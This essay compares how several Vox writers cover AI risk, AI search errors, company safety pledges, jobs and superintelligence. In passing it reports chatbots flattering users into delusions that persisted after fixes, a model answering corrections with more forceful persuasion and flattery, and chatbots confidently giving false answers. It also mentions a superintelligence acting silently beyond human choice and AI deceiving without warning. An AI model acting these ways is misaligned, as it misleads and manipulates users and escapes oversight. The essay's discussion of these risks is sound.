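Vox's coverage of AI-generated video that fall came from Estes's colleagues. Bryan Walsh wrote "OpenAI's Sora 2 is an unholy abomination," and a podcast team explained how to spot AI "slop." None of Estes's columns on Vox's technology page from those months is mainly about false answers in AI search. The Grokipedia column comes closest, because its argument depends on AI systems passing on bad material without detecting it.

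AI search engines and chatbots often give wrong answers about news. Nolan (2025), in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, reported on a March 2025 study in which AI search engines gave wrong answers over 60% of the time when citing news. Oppenheimer, a Miami Herald columnist, described tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which ten leading chatbots gave false responses on news topics 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard said this was because chatbots had become reluctant to say "I don't know." TechSpot reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, were wrong about one time in ten in a test that The New York Times commissioned from a start-up called Oumi.

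The figures of 60, 35 and 10 come from tests of different tasks on different products, so they can't be read as steady progress. NewsGuard's is the only like-for-like comparison among them, and its results got worse. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported that linking answers to real documents had made them more accurate, though still not fully reliable. It also described a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes and the model responded with more forceful persuasion, sometimes including flattery.

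The Google test also produced a scarier number, more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. That figure assumes that each of Google's five trillion searches a year produces an AI Overview and that a tenth of those are wrong. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) notes that many searches don't produce one, so the figure is too high by an unknown amount. An error rate of one in ten is bad enough, particularly since Common Sense Media's *Google Search* found that Google's AI features presented right and wrong answers in much the same way.

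### How evenly Estes checks claims

Estes is a skeptical columnist, but his record with alarming, easily repeated claims like the 57 million figure is mixed. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs is a warning, but it is also good advertising for a company that sells AI to employers. Estes put the forecast to a researcher who had spent years arguing that automation is not always bad for workers. He gave the layoff count less scrutiny, and the apparent mistake made AI look more destructive than the data showed.

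Estes was quicker to believe the worst about Grokipedia. Estes reports Musk's promise that the next version would be "10x better" but gives no sign of believing it. Estes based the "nuclear reaction" line on early analysis of a site that was three days old. Estes was more careful with the most serious claim, writing only that Grokipedia "might" contaminate other AI systems. Musk's record at X gave Estes reason to be suspicious, but it wasn't evidence of how many of the site's 885,279 articles were false.

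Estes may apply the same caution to predictions that AI will fail. That fall Vox ran his column "Don't get too excited about AI's downfall," although an editor may have written the headline.

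## How Future Perfect writers treat the same questions

When Future Perfect began, the division was roughly that Estes covered the harms AI does now and Future Perfect covered the end of the world. Since the fall of 2025, Future Perfect's writers have also advised an unhappy office worker and criticized people who predict doom.

### Catastrophe

Piper (2018) answered nine questions about how AI might become catastrophically dangerous in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*. Vox published the explainer on December 21, about two months after Future Perfect launched. Many readers would have heard Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk call AI a threat to humanity without knowing why anyone believed it.

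Piper started with what AI could already do, such as playing games, generating images and translating, and argued that it could one day surpass people at much more. Systems that learn from huge amounts of data sometimes solve problems in ways nobody expected, which matters more as they gain control over things people care about. Piper also raised recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at designing AI builds a better version of itself, which then builds a better one still. If that happened quickly, people would have little time to correct mistakes.

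Piper argued that advanced AI could permanently cut humanity off from a good future if people deployed it carelessly. She included skeptics, some of whom thought advanced AI was too far off to worry about yet. That objection looks weak now that the largest AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than people. Effective altruists used the explainer as an introduction to the subject, and the EA Handbook (2020) linked to it in its chapter on AI risk.

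Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter for Future Perfect, examined a more extreme version of the argument when Yudkowsky and Soares's book was new, in an article with a much harsher headline, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. Yudkowsky has put the odds that a superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5 percent. Soares told Samuel "above 95 percent" and objected to the word "risk," arguing that nobody in a car speeding toward a cliff would talk about "gravity risk." Both want all work on superintelligence to stop and would accept bombing data centers if nothing else worked.

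Samuel explains why they are so sure. Engineers who build a television know what each part does, but companies grow a large language model from text. Nobody understands exactly how the numbers inside it produce its answers, so bad behavior is hard to prevent. As an example of a near-term harm, Samuel describes chatbots that flattered some users into believing that they were messiahs or had discovered a new kind of math. Nobody trained the chatbots to do that, and the flattery continued after companies tried to stop it, even though ChatGPT will answer, if asked, that it shouldn't behave this way.

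Some people who build these systems object to the idea that nobody engineers them. In a comment at The Argument, a magazine Piper has written for since leaving Vox, a developer responded to one of Piper's examples by complaining that the industry had stopped taking credit for its engineering. The developer wrote that getting an agent to do anything complicated took very specific instructions and a lot of work. That is a fair correction to the image of a plant growing by itself. But people can work hard on the instructions without knowing what is going on inside the model, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares worry about.

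Samuel contrasts their case with the view that AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known statement of that view. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting them, which all happen at different speeds, and they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. In the future they describe, people and organizations stay mostly in control, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of many jobs.

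Samuel, who trained in philosophy, usually finds it easy to compare an argument with its counterargument, but here she kept switching between them, as with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. She concluded that each side has a worldview whose assumptions, values and ways of reading evidence support one another. That helps explain why a story about a flattering chatbot rarely changes anyone's mind, since one side sees a product defect that a company will fix and the other sees proof that the company can't fix it.

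The headline overstates this, because Yudkowsky and Soares do make an argument, and Samuel calls much of it "alarmingly compelling." A belief can also be part of a worldview without being false. Whether researchers can find out what aims a model has is a factual question, and better tools for looking inside models could change minds on both sides.

Shayna Korol, who wrote about AI for Future Perfect in late 2025, was openly skeptical the following spring in Vox's *No, AI is not the end of the world* (2026), subtitled "The case for AI realism." The article begins with the documentary *The AI Doc*, whose director, Daniel Roher, learned during filming that his wife was pregnant. He interviewed doomers and optimists about the world his son would live in and ended up calling himself an "apocaloptimist." Korol notes that Roher, who pictures AI as a "magic box floating in space," cares less about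 how it works than about whether it will replace us, and thinks the film came too late.

"Realism" is a broad term, and Yudkowsky would no doubt claim it too. The headline rejects the end of the world, but that is compatible with thinking AI very dangerous, and Korol had written about AI and biological weapons less than six months earlier. Estes similarly denied that Moltbook's bots were plotting an uprising but worried about the people behind them. Estes differs more from Samuel. Estes was responding to the news, which required only a few paragraphs dismissing one scare and not the general case for catastrophe. Samuel laid out that case at length, in terms its supporters would recognize, before objecting to it.

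### Company conduct

Estes asked Anthropic's Cat Wu in an interview what would happen to a customer's files. Future Perfect's writers have focused more on who controls the companies. While at the section, Piper covered OpenAI's plan to restructure in *Inside OpenAI’s multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company*, which described both the future of AI and tens of billions of dollars as at stake.

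OpenAI finished that restructuring on October 28, 2025. Korol wrote about it the next day in *There's a bigger story in the OpenAI for-profit news* (2025), arguing that it might entirely change how people approach risks from AI, "especially biological ones." In its summary line, Vox said that AI can help create bioweapons and asked whether it could also create safeguards.

This would be a catastrophe caused by misuse, in which a model helps someone past a technical step in making a pathogen. The same knowledge could help a laboratory design a vaccine or spot an outbreak sooner. Korol's subject is an extreme case of what Estes said worried him about agents, "the humans behind them." Estes could tell readers not to install OpenClaw, but people can't protect themselves from someone else's pathogen through what they buy. Companies would have to restrict what their models reveal, and governments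 would have to pay for defenses.

A company's structure matters because its safety pledges are mostly voluntary. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and now has a for-profit arm. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, says the nonprofit will still guide the business. In 2026, Vox's *The contradiction at the heart of OpenAI* asked whether the company could serve both humanity and its investors.

Anthropic faced a similar conflict that February over a safety pledge. Its old policy was to stop training if its AI reached a threshold, unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had replaced this rule with more flexible responses. An executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead."

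That is a reasonable account of the pressure on Anthropic, but the same reasoning would excuse dropping almost any promise that became hard to keep. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators. If they are right, readers should give such pledges little weight until a law backs them. A customer could at least test Wu's promise about backups.

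### Work

Samuel also writes an advice column, "Your Mileage May Vary," based on the idea that people hold several equally valid values that often conflict. In November 2025, the month of Estes's jobs column, Samuel replied to an AI engineer at a medium-sized ad agency in Vox's *Is AI being shoved down your throat at work?*. Managers with no engineering experience were pushing AI tools, and the engineer, a self-described conscientious objector, felt like a pariah for asking who benefited. The engineer wanted to know whether it was worth speaking up or better to keep quiet and pay the bills.

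Samuel replied that the engineer's colleagues probably hated the rollout too but feared for their jobs. She thought that fear was fair and declined to advise the engineer to "stick your neck out." The summary line on Vox's *Technology* page gives the alternative: "Resistance to exploitative AI starts with building a movement."

In his column, Estes asked whether AI was really behind the fall's layoffs. Samuel's advice is useful either way, since workers can object to how managers introduce a tool even if it never eliminates a job. It is also at least as practical as anything in Estes's newsletter. Its weakness is that some of the tools managers push may be good, and a movement against exploitative AI would need a way to distinguish those from the exploitative ones.

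Eric Levitz, who writes for Vox outside Future Perfect, took up Estes's question in March 2026 and used more economics than Estes did. His article on why AI probably won't take your job starts with employment data. US unemployment had stayed near 4 percent for two years. Customer service employment fell 10 percent from 2023 to 2024 and then held steady. A study of 12,000 European businesses found that firms adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent without cutting staff.

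Levitz reports that the main white-collar industries cut 1.9 percent of their staff between November 2022 and January 2026, which is unusual outside a recession. But hiring in the industries most exposed to AI began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, soon after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates. Tech and finance are especially sensitive to interest rates, so Levitz blames the Fed more than AI.

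Levitz also argues that a worker doesn't have to outperform a machine to stay employed. A translator who corrects a model's draft produces better text than the model alone, and cheaper translation leads people to buy more of it. People sometimes pay for a human even when they don't need one, which is partly why 67,500 Americans still work as travel agents.

Levitz's last argument is that AI may not be improving exponentially. METR measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes at least half the time, and had put the latest Claude at 14.5 hours. Levitz, drawing on criticism by Nathan Witkin of New York University, objects that METR timed only 140 people, mostly from its staff's networks, and paid them by the hour, which rewarded slowness. About a third of the tasks also had solutions online that a model might have memorized.

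These flaws are real, but they affect the 14.5-hour figure more than the trend. If everyone had dawdled equally, every task would look too long by the same proportion and the growth rate would be unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the errors grew with task length. Levitz offers some reason to think they did, because people were often working outside their expertise on the complex tasks. Even so, AI has continued to improve quickly since March, and this part of the article has aged worst.

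Levitz concedes that white-collar workers could lose out even if everything in the article is true. Programmers, for example, might keep their jobs at much lower pay once anyone can request software in plain English. Estes and Levitz mostly agree, although they work for different parts of the site. Both distrust confident forecasts of mass unemployment and cite how slowly employers have changed so far.

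### Superintelligence and its benefits

In *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem* (December 17, 2025), Samuel, a former religion editor of The Atlantic, asks whether people should want a superintelligence even if it were perfectly safe. The article opens with a story from the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law. Rabbi Eliezer, arguing over a legal question, summons miracles and finally a voice from heaven to prove he is right. Rabbi Yoshua replies that the law "is not in heaven," and the majority overrules Eliezer.

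Samuel first doubts that anyone can give an AI the right values, because philosophers have never agreed on what those are. Some choices may have no best answer, as when a woman wants to be both a nun and a mother. Joe Edelman, who co-leads a research group called the Meaning Alignment Institute, proposes training AI to recognize such choices and say "I don't know." The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that such an AI would leave many of the most important questions unanswered, and thinks people should want that.

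Yudkowsky is the optimist here, because he considers aligning a superintelligence an unsolved engineering problem and wants the machine built once somebody solves it. The machine would work out what each living person would want if they knew everything it knew, and act on the result. He calls this idea coherent extrapolated volition. Samuel asked whether such a machine should be able to decide to drop a bomb. Yudkowsky was "broadly okay with it" if 80 percent of humanity would be 80 percent coherent about wanting it. He added that the machine might do best to act silently, so that nobody had to choose whether to listen to it.

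Samuel objects that this could permanently crush legitimate minority views everywhere, leaving the people who hold them no other country to move to. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, told her that even a god-like intelligence "could not decide for us what we want." Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told her that even people who don't worry about existential risk face an "existentialist risk," the loss of people's role in making meaning.

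This is a strong argument against a machine that decides everything, but a weaker one against a machine that decides only a few things. If an AI quietly prevented a nuclear war, hardly anyone would feel they had lost a choice that gave their life meaning. Much depends on whether a system that powerful would stop there, and on who could make it stop. Samuel's worry is about AI that works as intended, so it fits neither Piper's explainer nor Estes's columns.

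Bryan Walsh, Future Perfect's editor, took a more optimistic view that season in "We're running out of good ideas. AI might be how we find new ones." According to its summary line, AI's best use might be "restarting the world's idea machine." Estes expected a much smaller benefit from agents, help with chores like an email inbox, but he could test that within a week. A promise about the world's supply of ideas takes years to check, which makes it easy to exaggerate. Korol raised a risk of the same ambition in a Future Perfect article on research with human subjects. According to that article's summary line, AI could "send us backward" on ethics. Walsh has also been critical of some uses of AI, and called OpenAI's video app an abomination.

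### Section, writer or assignment

Walsh's article on ideas ran in "The Case for Growth," a different section from the one Walsh edits. Levitz's "The most likely AI apocalypse" appeared in The Highlight, with a summary line about AI leading most humans into "an inescapable trap." Within about four months, Levitz published both that article and a jobs article listing reasons for white-collar workers to relax. Levitz sees no contradiction, and writes in the jobs article that the threat deserves to be taken seriously and that earlier essays had made the case for alarm.

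A Vox writer's section is a better guide to the questions they ask about AI than to how frightened they are. Estes usually asks what a reader should do about a product this month. Samuel uses philosophy to ask what people ought to want, sometimes for the rest of history. Levitz uses labor statistics to look a few years ahead. Future Perfect also publishes numbered forecasts and grades itself on them. Of its 25 forecasts for 2025, 19 came true and four failed. Columns that advise against an app can also be wrong, but nobody tracks how often they are.

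Each approach has critics outside Vox. Merchant, a technology writer, wrote *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that many colleagues saw a decent chance of extinction by 2030. Merchant declares that AI will not exterminate the human race and that what big tech is really doing is bad enough, but he thinks the fear could help a movement against the companies. His certainty about extinction is as hard to justify as Soares's 95 percent, since both depend on how systems that don't yet exist would behave.

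The security researcher Nicholas Carlini thinks the two camps are worrying about the same thing to different degrees. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, he asks people who fear doom to talk to the public about serious risks that people are willing to hear about, and asks everyone else to see doom as their own worry taken one step further. People who fear a deceptive AI could reply that this last step might come without warning. But Samuel had already tried something close to what Carlini wants, using the example of chatbots that flatter their users to explain why two men in Berkeley expect everyone to die.
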